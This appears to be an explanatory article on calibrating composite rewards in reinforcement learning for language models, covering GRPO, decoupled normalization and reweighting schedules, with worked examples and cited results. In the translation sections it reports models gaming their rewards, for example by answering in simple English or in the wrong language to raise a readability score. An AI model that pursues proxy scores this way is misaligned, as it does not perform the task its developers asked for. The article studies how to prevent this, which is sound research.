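# Dynamic calibration of composite reward functions in reinforcement learning

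## What a composite reward is and how one component comes to dominate it

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is the reward. The system may be a robot arm or a game player, but in most recent work it is a language model that answers prompts. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every response it could give.

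A single score rarely covers everything a developer wants. An answer to a mathematics problem should be right, but it should also follow a layout that a grading program can read, and it should not run to thirty pages. A composite reward puts such demands into one number, most often a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is one of the separate scores, called a component, and each w is that component's weight. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model, uses about the simplest composite reward possible, with one component for accuracy and one for format, weighted equally.

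The weights in a composite reward are an unreliable guide to how much each component influences training. A component with a small weight can determine most of what the policy learns. This is called dominance here. Dynamic calibration rescales or reweights the components during training to prevent accidental dominance. To understand why dominance arises, we need to trace how a reward produces an update.

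### From a reward to an update

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from the expected reward, J(θ) = E[R], which the whole family of methods maximizes. Here θ is the policy's adjustable parameters, and the average is over responses the policy produces. Differentiating J gives an update rule that samples a response, computes which change in the parameters would make that response more probable, and moves them in that direction in proportion to the reward. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, uses this rule.

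A policy trained on raw rewards learns from a very noisy signal, partly because a raw reward means little by itself. A reward of seven is good if the policy usually earns five on that prompt and bad if it usually earns nine. Later algorithms therefore replace the reward with the advantage, which measures how much better a response scored than expected. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the size of the advantage determines the size of the change.

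Something has to supply the "expected" part. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard method before 2024, trains a second network to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the average reward of this group serves as the expectation. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation:

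advantage of response i = (Rᵢ − group mean of R) / (group standard deviation of R)

Every token of the response receives this one number. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the policy, but that limit does not depend on which components produced the reward.

Dividing by the standard deviation produces very large advantages for the odd one out in a near-unanimous group. If one response in a group of sixteen is correct and the other fifteen are wrong, the correct one sits 0.94 above the mean on a 0-or-1 score, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.25 gives it an advantage of 3.75. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions that almost every response gets right or almost every response gets wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out, though this may hurt training where learning from a lone success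 is important.

### A group of four responses

Suppose a policy answers one prompt four times, and two equally weighted components score each answer. One gives a 1 if the answer is correct, and the other gives a 1 if it is short.

| Response | Correct | Short | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |

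The sums average 0.75. The squared distances from that mean add up to 0.75, and dividing by three, one less than the group size, gives a variance of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Hence 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for A, B and C, and −0.75/0.5 = −1.5 for D. (This is the sample standard deviation. Some papers divide by four instead, which gives 0.58 and −1.73 and changes nothing of substance.)

A short wrong answer gets the same reward as the correct one. Because there are two short wrong answers, the update pushes twice towards brevity without correctness for every push towards correctness. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains the general problem: under equal weights, the profiles (1,0) and (0,1) have the same total, so later steps can't distinguish them once they are summed. Dividing by the standard deviation discards more information. *GDPO* (Liu,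 Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that in groups of two responses, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, namely −0.71 and 0.71, although a response that satisfies both components presumably deserves the stronger push.

Doubling the weight on brevity produces a result worse than a tie. The sums become 1, 2, 2 and 0, with a mean of 1.25. The correct answer A falls below the mean and receives an advantage of −0.26, so the update makes the only correct answer in the group less likely. *GDEPO* (2026) proves more generally that the other components in the sum can give a correct response a negative advantage.

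### What calibration changes

A trainer who dislikes these numbers can intervene in three places.

A designer can change the scale of a component, for example by shrinking a style score that runs from 0 to 100 to a range of 0 to 1, or change its weight. In the group of four, doubling the weight on correctness instead of brevity gives advantages of 1.22 for A, 0 for B and C, and −1.22 for D, which is closer to what most people would want. In a weighted sum, multiplying a score by ten has the same effect as multiplying its weight by ten, but the two changes have different purposes. Rescaling removes arbitrary differences in units, while a weight is meant to express importance, which it can do only once those differences are removed.

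Composite rewards also differ in the rule that combines their components. *DVAO* (2026) contrasts two common rules. The first takes a weighted sum of the rewards and computes one advantage from the total. The second, decoupled normalization, computes an advantage for each component and takes a weighted sum of those advantages. Under a third rule, gating, a secondary component gives reward only if the main one has.

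Scales and weights can be set once, before training, and then stay fixed. Calibration is dynamic when the training program recomputes scales or weights during training from quantities it measures. The case for doing this is that the causes of one component's dominance change as training proceeds.

### Larger spread

An advantage depends only on how rewards differ between responses in a group. A component therefore contributes more when it varies more across those responses, and its average has no effect.

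The contribution has an exact form if the components are statistically independent. Let sₖ be the standard deviation of component k within the group. Multiplying a score by wₖ multiplies its standard deviation by wₖ, so the weighted component has variance (wₖsₖ)². Variances of independent quantities add. The variance of the composite reward is therefore the total of these terms, and component k supplies the share

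(wₖsₖ)² / ((w₁s₁)² + (w₂s₂)² + … + (wₙsₙ)²)

If a reward gives equal weight to correctness, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a style score, with a standard deviation of 5, their variances are 0.25 and 25. Style then accounts for 25/25.25, or 99%, of the reward's variance. The standard deviation of the sum is about 5.02, so getting the answer right raises the advantage by 1/5.02, or about 0.2, while a style score one standard deviation above average raises it by almost 1. A modest gain in style therefore outweighs the whole difference between a right and a wrong answer. Because each component's contribution to the variance scales with the square of its weight, correctness would need ten times the weight of style for the two to contribute equally.

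Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion by a different method in *MO-GRPO*. They prove that, for large groups and uncorrelated components, the correlation between a component and the GRPO advantage equals the component's standard deviation divided by the total reward's. The square of this correlation is the component's share of the variance, as described above. In their simulation, two normally distributed components have standard deviations of 1 and 5. The first has almost no visible effect on the advantages, and by the formula it contributes about 4% of the variance.

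Real components are seldom independent. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives the general identity, in which the variance of the sum equals the sum of all the covariances, including each component's covariance with itself. In the group of four, correctness has a variance of 0.25 and brevity 0.33, and their covariance is −0.17 because no response is both correct and short. That covariance counts twice in the sum, so the total variance is 0.25. Correctness then has a correlation of 0.33 with the advantage, and brevity 0.58. The advantage therefore tracks brevity more closely than correctness, even though both components run from 0 to 1 and carry the same weight.

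Dependence between components does not necessarily reduce the effect of scale, either. Hu and colleagues give an example with four responses and three reward components. Two of the components are almost perfectly correlated with each other and only weakly correlated with the third. The third varies on a larger scale, and its own variance makes up 91.1% of the total.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation does not stop one component from dominating, because it scales the whole sum by one factor and leaves the components' proportions unchanged.

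A translation experiment by Ichihara and colleagues shows how this affects a trained model. They trained small language models to translate English into Japanese with two rewards, an automatic measure of translation accuracy and a score for how easy the Japanese is to read. In the run whose training curves they plot, readability consistently had the larger standard deviation. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on the sum of the two rewards raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one printed sample, the model gained readability by answering in simple English, which contains no difficult Japanese words. A separate language model, used as a judge, preferred the trained model to the untrained one in only 35.6% of comparisons. Accuracy also fell for Sarashina, a Japanese model, from 0.66 to 0.62, but the judge preferred its trained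 version 66% of the time, so training dominated by one component can still bring some real improvement.

A component's spread also changes during training, even when the weights stay fixed. If a fraction p of responses earn a 1 on a 0-or-1 score, the score's standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), which is 0.5 when half of them earn it and 0.22 when 95% do. If correctness is scored this way and added with equal weight to an independent component whose standard deviation stays at 0.5, its share of the total reward's variance falls from half to 16% as the fraction of correct responses rises from 50% to 95%.

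### When a component stops varying

In the extreme case, where every response in a group earns the same value C on a component, that component disappears from the update. It adds C to each total and to the group mean, so subtracting the mean removes it, and the standard deviation does not change. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) prove in *Goldilocks RL* that once an auxiliary reward has settled to a constant, adding it to a correctness reward gives the same advantage as correctness alone.

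This state is called saturation, and some components reach it quickly. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, reports that in Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's results, the format reward typically reached its maximum within about 60 training steps. After that, it no longer influenced the policy. It would do so again if the policy drifted and some responses broke the format, because the reward would then vary between responses.

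A component cancels only when its values in a group are exactly equal, which an average close to the maximum does not guarantee. Wang and colleagues stress that a nearly saturated component keeps substantial influence wherever it still varies within groups. For example, if each response independently has a 95% chance of being short enough, 56% of groups of sixteen still contain at least one that is too long. If exactly one response in a group is too long and all sixteen score the same on everything else, that response receives an advantage of −3.75, equal in size and opposite in sign to that of the lone correct answer above.

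### More frequent payout

The same cancellation weakens components that responses rarely satisfy. If each response succeeds with probability p, all G responses in a group get the same score, either all successes or all failures, with probability p^G + (1−p)^G, as Mahrooghi and colleagues note. With sixteen responses per group, this happens in 44% of groups for a hard problem with p = 0.05, but in only about 0.003% for a component that half the responses satisfy.

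When all responses in a GRPO group have the same correctness score, the advantage comes entirely from the other reward components. If only one of them varies, its weight w cancels, because GRPO divides w times the component's distance from its mean by w times its standard deviation. A length penalty with a weight of 0.01 then produces advantages as large as one with a weight of 1. A small weight therefore limits a component's influence only in groups where the main component also varies.

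*OrderGrad* (2026) reports a run that fits this account. Its GRPO baseline used a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.2 times the response's length as a fraction of 3,072 tokens, so the penalty could never exceed a fifth of the reward for correctness. Training ended in poor performance and collapsed outputs. The paper attributes this to interference from the length penalty but does not trace the collapse to groups with tied correctness, so the mechanism is a plausible but undemonstrated explanation of that run.

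A component's influence also depends on how often it rewards a response. *HPO* (2026), a paper on training with sparse rewards, calculates that a response gets a positive advantage from a 0-or-1 component with probability p(1 − p^(G−1)), where p is the probability that a response receives a 1 and G is the group size. In groups of sixteen, this is about 5% for p = 0.05 and 50% for p = 0.5, so the second component reinforces responses ten times as often.

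Designers often include a frequently earned reward on purpose. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) trained agents on multi-turn tasks, either with a single pass-or-fail reward or with a denser one that credits partial progress. Averaged over five runs, the policy finished 0.038 below its untrained score with the pass-or-fail reward and 0.041 above it with the dense reward. A version of the dense reward with only three levels kept 96% of the gain over pass-or-fail. The paper's explanation is that any difference in score helps in groups where every response would otherwise fail. The dense reward determines the update in groups where every response has the same final outcome, which makes it useful but also allows it to dominate.

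Whether partial credit is harmless depends on what it leads the model to learn. The code-writing reward of Hu and colleagues has seven components. A program that parses, compiles and runs in the right format earns 0.40 even if it fails the tests, and up to 0.30 more for resembling the reference solution. Passing every test adds 0.60, with a further bonus of up to 0.20 for speed. When they trained their smallest model on this sum with GRPO, the share of test problems for which its program ran without errors rose from 61.4% to 87.7%. The share it solved rose from 1.75% to 3.07%, or from four to seven of the 228 problems. A program must run before it can pass, so the early gains may be a necessary stage, but they are mostly in the component that earned reward most often.

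Designers of reward functions knew about this hazard before language models. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) computed a reward for every state an agent could pass through on its way to a goal, and all the intermediate rewards were negative. Positive rewards could have made the intermediate states more attractive than the goal.

### Easier attainment

A policy may learn to satisfy one component much sooner than another, even when both have the same range and weight. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on mathematics problems with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward reached its maximum within roughly the first 100 steps, and correctness fell as the length reward rose. The same thing happened when they standardized each component separately, so a difference in spread cannot be the whole explanation.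 A more likely explanation is that writing less is a single habit that works on every problem, whereas answering correctly requires different knowledge for each.

Accuracy fell mainly on problems that need long reasoning. For the larger DeepSeek-R1-7B, GRPO cut the share of over-long answers on AIME, a hard math competition, from 85.6% to 2.1%, but accuracy there fell from 55.4% to 50.2%. On the four other benchmarks, accuracy rose by between half a point and three and a half points, so a developer who looked only at those would have concluded that shortening answers did not reduce accuracy.

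Liu and colleagues tried the obvious response on the 7B model, lowering the weight of the easy component. They held the correctness weight at 1 and set the length weight to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Under GRPO, the share of over-long answers on AIME moved by less than half a percentage point at 0.75 and 0.5, and lowering the weight from 0.75 to 0.5 did not consistently loosen the length constraint. The model clearly began to write longer answers again only at 0.25. The weight had to fall far enough to offset the gap in difficulty between the two components, and the size of that gap cannot be determined in advance from the reward function.

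## Putting the components on a common scale

Decoupled normalization standardizes each reward component within the group before summing. It subtracts the component's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so a style score from 0 to 100 and a correctness score from 0 to 1 both enter the sum with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. GRPO instead sums the components first and then divides by the standard deviation of the total, which leaves their proportions unchanged.

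Ichihara and colleagues published this method as MO-GRPO in September 2025. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, published GDPO, which adds one step.

### The calculation

For each component k and each response i in the group, compute a standardized score:

zₖᵢ = (rₖᵢ − group mean of rₖ) / (group standard deviation of rₖ)

Multiply each standardized score by the component's weight and add:

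Aᵢ = w₁z₁ᵢ + w₂z₂ᵢ + … + wₙzₙᵢ

MO-GRPO uses this sum as the advantage, with every weight equal to 1. GDPO also subtracts the mean of the sums and divides by their standard deviation, both computed over all responses to all prompts in the training batch.

In the group of four responses from the previous section, correctness has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and brevity has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.577. Before the batch step, the results are:

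| Response | Correct | Short | Standardized correctness | Standardized brevity | Decoupled advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.866 | 0.634 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.866 | 0.366 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.866 | 0.366 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.866 | −1.366 | −1.5 |

The correct answer now scores higher than the short wrong ones instead of tying with them, because being correct raises a response by 1/0.5 = 2, while being short raises it by 1/0.577 = 1.73. Correctness counts for more here only because the group is more lopsided on it, which makes its standard deviation smaller and the gap between success and failure larger after dividing. If two responses had been correct and only one short, being short would have counted for more. B and C together still receive slightly more upward push (0.73) than A does (0.63).

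Standardized scores average zero in every group, so the batch mean is already zero and the batch step only divides by the batch standard deviation. This keeps the size of the update steady. The sum of n uncorrelated standardized components has a standard deviation of √n, so without the division every added component would enlarge the update. Liu and colleagues report that runs without this step occasionally failed to converge. Dividing the whole batch by one number preserves the differences between groups, but that number depends on what else is in the batch. If half the groups have no variation on any component, their zeros lower the batch standard deviation by a factor of √2, and the advantages in the other groups grow by 41%.

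### What adding first hides

Liu and colleagues' main argument for decoupling is that adding the components before normalizing destroys information. With groups of two responses and two 0-or-1 components, GRPO either makes no update or assigns advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. Decoupled normalization can also assign −1.41 and 1.41, which happens when one response satisfies both components and the other satisfies neither, because each component contributes ±0.71. Totals of 1 and 2 still give −0.71 and 0.71, since the component that both responses satisfy contributes nothing.

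Liu and colleagues count the distinct sets of advantages that decoupled normalization and GRPO can each produce. The count grows much faster under decoupled normalization as the group size or the number of components increases.

One of the paper's examples does not work. It has three responses that each total 1, with scores of (1, 1, 0) on one component and (0, 0, 1) on the other, and the paper states that GDPO would give non-zero advantages where GRPO gives none. But the standardized scores are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which add to zero for every response. The same happens whenever two equally weighted 0-or-1 components are exact opposites within a group. Decoupling separates tied totals only when the components differ in spread, as in the group of four, or when their weights differ.

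A higher count of distinct advantages also does not prove that the advantages are better, since adding a random number to each reward would break ties too. The count shows that decoupled normalization can express differences that GRPO cannot, but whether those differences help must be tested experimentally.

### Equal influence in any units

Ichihara and colleagues prove that, for large groups and K uncorrelated components, every component has a correlation of 1/√K with the MO-GRPO advantage. In their simulation with two components whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, this correlation is 0.71 for both, compared with about 0.20 and 0.98 under GRPO.

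When components are correlated, the formula becomes

correlation of component k with the advantage = (1 + Zₖ) / √(K + Y)

where Zₖ adds up component k's correlations with each of the others, and Y adds up all the Zs. Two components always share the same Z, so their influence is equal however they are related. In the group of four, correctness and brevity each have a correlation of 0.46 with the decoupled advantage, against 0.33 and 0.58 under GRPO.

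With three or more components, correlations with the advantage can differ even after standardizing. If two components are exact copies of each other and a third is uncorrelated with them, each copy has a correlation of 2/√5, or 0.89, with the advantage, and the third has 0.45. A designer who scores politeness twice under different names has doubled its weight, and standardizing does not reveal this.

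Ichihara and colleagues also prove that multiplying a component by any positive number, or adding a constant to it, does not change how MO-GRPO ranks responses. Subtracting the mean removes the constant, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the multiplier. They show that GRPO lacks this property. In the group of four, doubling the raw brevity score pushed the correct answer below the mean under GRPO, but it has no effect under decoupled normalization.

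For the same reason, weights have to be applied after standardization. Doubling the raw correctness score before standardizing it has no effect. Applying a correctness weight of 2 to the standardized scores gives A an advantage of 2.13, B and C −0.13 each, and D −1.87. A poorly chosen weight can still do harm. For example, a brevity weight of 2 gives A an advantage of −0.23. Weighting standardized scores also doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length, GDPO, like GRPO, showed a clear change only at 0.25.

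### Leaving out the standard deviation

If the trouble with GRPO comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation, one option is to skip that step, as Dr. GRPO does. This restores one of the lost distinctions. In a group of two, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.5 and 0.5, while totals of 0 and 2 give −1 and 1. Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2, a released model, was also trained without the division, using a combination of outcome rewards, length penalties and a reward for consistent language.

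Dr. GRPO removes GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but one component can still dominate because that division doesn't change the components' proportions. Ichihara and colleagues derive the same dependence on spread for Dr. GRPO as for GRPO. Liu and colleagues find that Dr. GRPO produces only slightly more distinct advantage values than GRPO for groups larger than two. The experiments in both papers include Dr. GRPO, or GRPO without the standard deviation, as a comparison.

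### Bandits, translation and instruction following

Ichihara and colleagues began with a toy problem in which a policy chooses among 50 actions, each with a fixed hidden value. Three rewards measure that value with random error, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second reward also subtracts a tenth of the first. Over five random seeds, MO-GRPO found a better policy sooner, while GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. This set-up favours standardization because the component with the largest spread is also the least informative, but a component can also have a large spread because it measures something important.

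Their translation experiments, which use rewards for accuracy and readability, are closer to practice. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the judge preferred the trained model to the untrained one.

| Model and target language | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, Japanese | 66.0 | 68.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen, Japanese | 53.0 | 69.6 | 88.8 |
| Llama, Japanese | 35.6 | 42.6 | 68.8 |
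| Qwen, Chinese | 53.9 | 62.4 | 68.1 |
| Llama, Chinese | 33.2 | 28.3 | 71.7 |

MO-GRPO won in every row without lowering any model's accuracy score. Sarashina scored 0.69 on accuracy, close to the 0.70 it scored when trained on accuracy alone, and its readability score still rose. The win rates are harder to interpret for Qwen in Japanese. The judge preferred the trained model 88.8% of the time, even though MO-GRPO left accuracy at 0.67 and raised readability only from 0.66 to 0.67, so the two training rewards barely captured whatever the judge preferred. Ichihara and colleagues used no human evaluators.

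Much of MO-GRPO's gain over GRPO in the Chinese runs came from closing a single loophole. Llama learned to raise its readability score by writing in other languages. The share of its output not in Chinese rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% with GRPO and 70.7% with Dr. GRPO, but fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, the share dropped to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO. The win rates were then 71.5% and 74.0%, a gap of 2.5 points, compared with 38.5 points without the penalty.

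For general instruction following, Ichihara and colleagues combined a learned quality score with a score for staying near the length of a reference answer. The two conflict because the quality score tends to favour long answers. GRPO raised Llama's quality score from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues regard leaving the scores unchanged as the best outcome when both rewards matter and conflict. The same result would also occur if two opposed components, forced to equal strength, cancelled each other and left the policy little to learn from.

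### Tool calling, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model must name the right external function and fill in its parameters. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 for 100 steps with four responses per prompt, repeated each run five times, and averaged the results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard benchmark.

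| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO scored higher on both accuracy and format at both model sizes, with an accuracy lead of 2.6 points for the small model and 1.7 for the larger one. These gaps were smaller than the improvement that either method made over the untrained model. The benchmark averages don't include the spread across the five runs, so the 0.6-point lead on format at 3B is hard to judge.

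The most striking figure is the 0% for GRPO without the standard deviation, which learned correctness in training about as well as GDPO but never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. Judging by the arithmetic, the cause may be more specific, though they did not test this. When all four responses earn the same correctness score, GRPO divides by a small standard deviation, which scales up any difference in format to the size of other reward differences. Without that division, a format difference remains a fraction of a point, while correctness differences can reach six points.

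In the mathematics runs, with one component for correctness and one for length, the trained models reached these accuracies, in percent, on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | R1-1.5B: GRPO | R1-1.5B: GDPO | R1-7B: GRPO | R1-7B: GDPO | Qwen3-4B: GRPO | Qwen3-4B: GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 83.6 | 86.2 | 94.1 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.9 |
| AIME | 23.1 | 29.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 54.6 | 56.9 |
| AMC | 64.5 | 69.0 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 85.2 | 84.3 |
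| Minerva | 43.5 | 44.0 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 52.4 | 51.9 |
| Olympiad | 44.3 | 46.6 | 60.2 | 59.7 | 66.8 | 67.5 |

GDPO was more accurate in ten of the fifteen comparisons, GRPO in four, and one was a tie. GRPO never led by more than 0.9 points. GDPO's advantage over GRPO was largest for the smallest model and on AIME, the hardest benchmark. The three models scored 29.8%, 55.4% and 63.7% on AIME before training, and all three scored lower after training with either method, so GDPO's advantage there was a smaller drop in accuracy.

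The results for length are more consistent, with GDPO leaving fewer responses over the limit in all fifteen comparisons. On AIME, 0.2% of R1-7B's responses exceeded the limit with GDPO, against 2.1% with GRPO. In the training curves for R1-1.5B, correctness began to fall and the longest responses grew sharply after about 400 steps of GRPO, while under GDPO correctness kept rising and the longest responses kept getting shorter.

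In a further experiment on code, programs earned a reward for the share of tests they passed, and a length reward only if they passed them all. GDPO raised the pass rate on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. When a reward for running without errors was added, GDPO's pass rates were within 0.7 points of GRPO's in either direction, but it had fewer over-long responses and fewer faulty programs on every benchmark.

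### Changing only the order of operations

GDPO differs from GRPO in both the separate standardization and the batch step, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) report a narrower test in *Two is better than one*. They train language models without giving them correct answers, using two rewards that come from the model itself. The first scores a response by the share of the group that reached the same final answer. The second, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-word probabilities are from uniform, and so rewards confidence. Self-certainty has a larger spread than the agreement score, which runs from 0 to 1.

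They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B twice with equal weights, once standardizing each component before adding and once adding before standardizing, and kept everything else the same. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 73.0% with separate standardization and 69.4% without it, then fell to 67.2% and 46.5%, respectively, by step 280.

Joarder and colleagues also measured how strongly each component affected the model's word probabilities. When they added the components before standardizing, self-certainty's effect was 10 to 20 times as large as agreement's throughout training. When they standardized each component separately, the two effects were of the same order of magnitude, with agreement's slightly larger. This is the most direct evidence that decoupling changes the components' influence as intended, because the other experiments infer that influence from final scores.

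Each curve in the comparison is a single run, and the order of operations may not be the only difference between the two versions. Two uncorrelated standardized components with weights of 0.5 add up to a standard deviation of 0.71, and the decoupled run had no batch step to restore it to 1. Its advantages were therefore probably somewhat smaller, which might by itself have slowed its decline. Joarder and colleagues argue that only the order of operations can explain the difference, but their argument relies on both versions producing advantages with a standard deviation of about 1.

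Balancing the components did not stabilize training, either. Both runs also penalized the 2% of words that most reduce the variety of the model's output. Without that penalty, a run with separate standardization fell from 56.6% on GSM8K at step 240 to 1.1% at step 260.

### What standardizing erases

A standardized score measures how a response compares with the others in its group, in units of that group's spread, so it doesn't preserve the absolute size of the differences. In a group of two, each component's standardized scores show only which response scored higher, so a lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 100.

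Standardizing the scores is useful if their differences in scale are arbitrary and harmful if the designer intended them. In tool calling, the correctness score spans six points and the format score spans one. If the designer chose those ranges to make correctness matter more, GDPO removes that emphasis, and only an explicit weight on the standardized scores can restore it. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal influence can be wrong when priorities differ, as with safety and style, or when one score is less reliable than another. They leave weighting to future work.

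The loss does the most damage when a component barely varies. Suppose that A is the only correct response of four, and that a style score gives 0.50 to A, B and C and 0.51 to D. The style scores have a standard deviation of 0.005, so D's standardized style score is 1.5, the same as A's standardized score for correctness. When the two standardized scores are added, A and D each receive an advantage of 1.0, and B and C each receive −1.0. Under GRPO, the same raw scores give A an advantage of 1.50 and D −0.49. Decoupled normalization thus rewards a trivial difference in style as much as a correct answer, and if that difference is a scoring error, the policy learns from the error.

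Components near saturation behave the same way. Suppose eight responses in a group of sixteen are correct, and one of those eight exceeds the length limit. The long correct answer gets 0.97 for correctness and −3.75 for length, a total of −2.78. A short wrong answer gets −0.97 and 0.25, a total of −0.72. The update therefore discourages the long correct answer almost four times as strongly as a short wrong one, whereas GRPO on the summed rewards gives both an advantage of −0.85.

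This effect may explain part of GDPO's success in limiting response length. Once nearly all responses fit the limit, each remaining violation receives a very large penalty, which would produce the steady fall in the longest responses that Liu and colleagues observed. A penalty that large is desirable when the limit is strict, but it is a distortion when the limit is only a mild preference.

A constant component has a standard deviation of zero, so programs add a small number δ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A larger δ would also shrink the standardized scores of components that are nearly constant. With δ = 0.1, D's style score in the example falls from 1.5 to 0.07, while A's correctness score falls only to 1.25. But 0.1 is large for a score that runs from 0 to 1 and negligible for one that runs from 0 to 100, so choosing δ brings back the dependence on units that standardizing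 was supposed to remove.

### A run of failures

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes an unsuccessful attempt to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. The reward had five components: overlap with the reference answer, grounding in the retrieved text, cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions. Verma standardized each component within the group, combined the results, and named the method Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization (GDPO). It shares its abbreviation and core step with NVIDIA's method, but Verma presents it as a separate development.

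None of four versions of separate standardization beat the existing system. That system added the components into one reward, gave credit for good behaviour only when the answer was also correct, and limited updates on the words most responsible for a loss of variety. Verma calls the result "a clean negative", but the evidence is weaker than that. One version crashed or became unstable, and another ran out of memory at about step 213. A third had learned nothing by about step 250, and Verma gives no measured score for the fourth, the plain five-component version. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of separate standardization, because the existing system used a different reward rule.

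Verma blames correlation between the components. An agent that searches well tends to ground its answers better but also to spend more, so the separately standardized scores partly cancel. But Ichihara and colleagues' translation rewards were also negatively correlated, and standardizing them separately helped. Verma's other diagnosis, dilution, fits the formulas better. Five uncorrelated components with equal weights each contribute a fifth of the advantage's variance, so answer quality would have had a fifth of the influence and four secondary measures the rest. If dilution was the problem, the remedy is to give answer quality a larger weight after standardization.

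### Taking the scale from more than one group

Near-constant components cause trouble because the group is a very small sample for estimating a component's normal spread. An older approach in reinforcement learning estimates the scale over a longer period. One example is PopArt, a 2016 algorithm by Hado van Hasselt and colleagues, which Ichihara and colleagues list among the forerunners of their method. PopArt was designed for agents that learn to predict future reward in tasks where rewards can differ by many orders of magnitude. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the prediction targets and uses them to standardize the targets. Whenever those statistics change, it also adjusts the network's final layer so that existing predictions stay the same when converted back to the original scale.

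Ichihara and colleagues tried a simpler version for translation. They measured each reward's mean and standard deviation on data from 2021 and used those values throughout training. The resulting model did not sacrifice accuracy for readability and performed only slightly worse than MO-GRPO. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than standardizing within each group.

A fixed scale preserves real differences in size. If style scores normally have a standard deviation of 0.1, a lead of 0.01 stays a tenth of a standard deviation even in a group where nothing else varies. But a fixed scale requires an extra measurement before training, and that measurement can go out of date. Ichihara and colleagues found that reward statistics differed between domains in other translation data, which made learning with a fixed scale unstable. A running estimate adapts, but with a delay, and a component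 such as format can lose nearly all its variation within a few dozen steps.

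## Adjusting weights from the rewards observed during training

Standardizing gives every component the same influence at every step, but the model learns some components faster than others. It may learn formatting in fifty steps and need the whole run to learn correctness. Fixed weights do not account for this difference. Adjusting the weights takes the least computation when it uses only numbers that the training program already logs: the step count and the mean and standard deviation of each component's scores. Rules that compare the components' gradients or their place on a trade-off front need more computation.

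### Preset schedules

The simplest dynamic weight depends only on the step count. In *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer questions about pictures. The model answers each question twice. The first time, it receives the picture and writes a description, a knowledge graph (a list of facts such as "angle A has angle B"), its reasoning and an answer. It gets one point for the right answer and one for the right format. The second time, it receives only the question and its own graph. A right answer then gets one point plus a bonus that shrinks as the graph gets longer.

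Each answer gets its own standardized advantage, and the program mixes the two with these weights:

graph weight = min(1, t/T)

picture weight = 1 − graph weight

Here t is the current step and T is 30% of the run's steps. With about 47,000 questions in batches of 20, T is roughly 700 steps, and the two advantages have equal weight around step 350. The length penalty rises from zero on the same schedule, so the model can learn to write a usable graph before training pushes it to write a short one.

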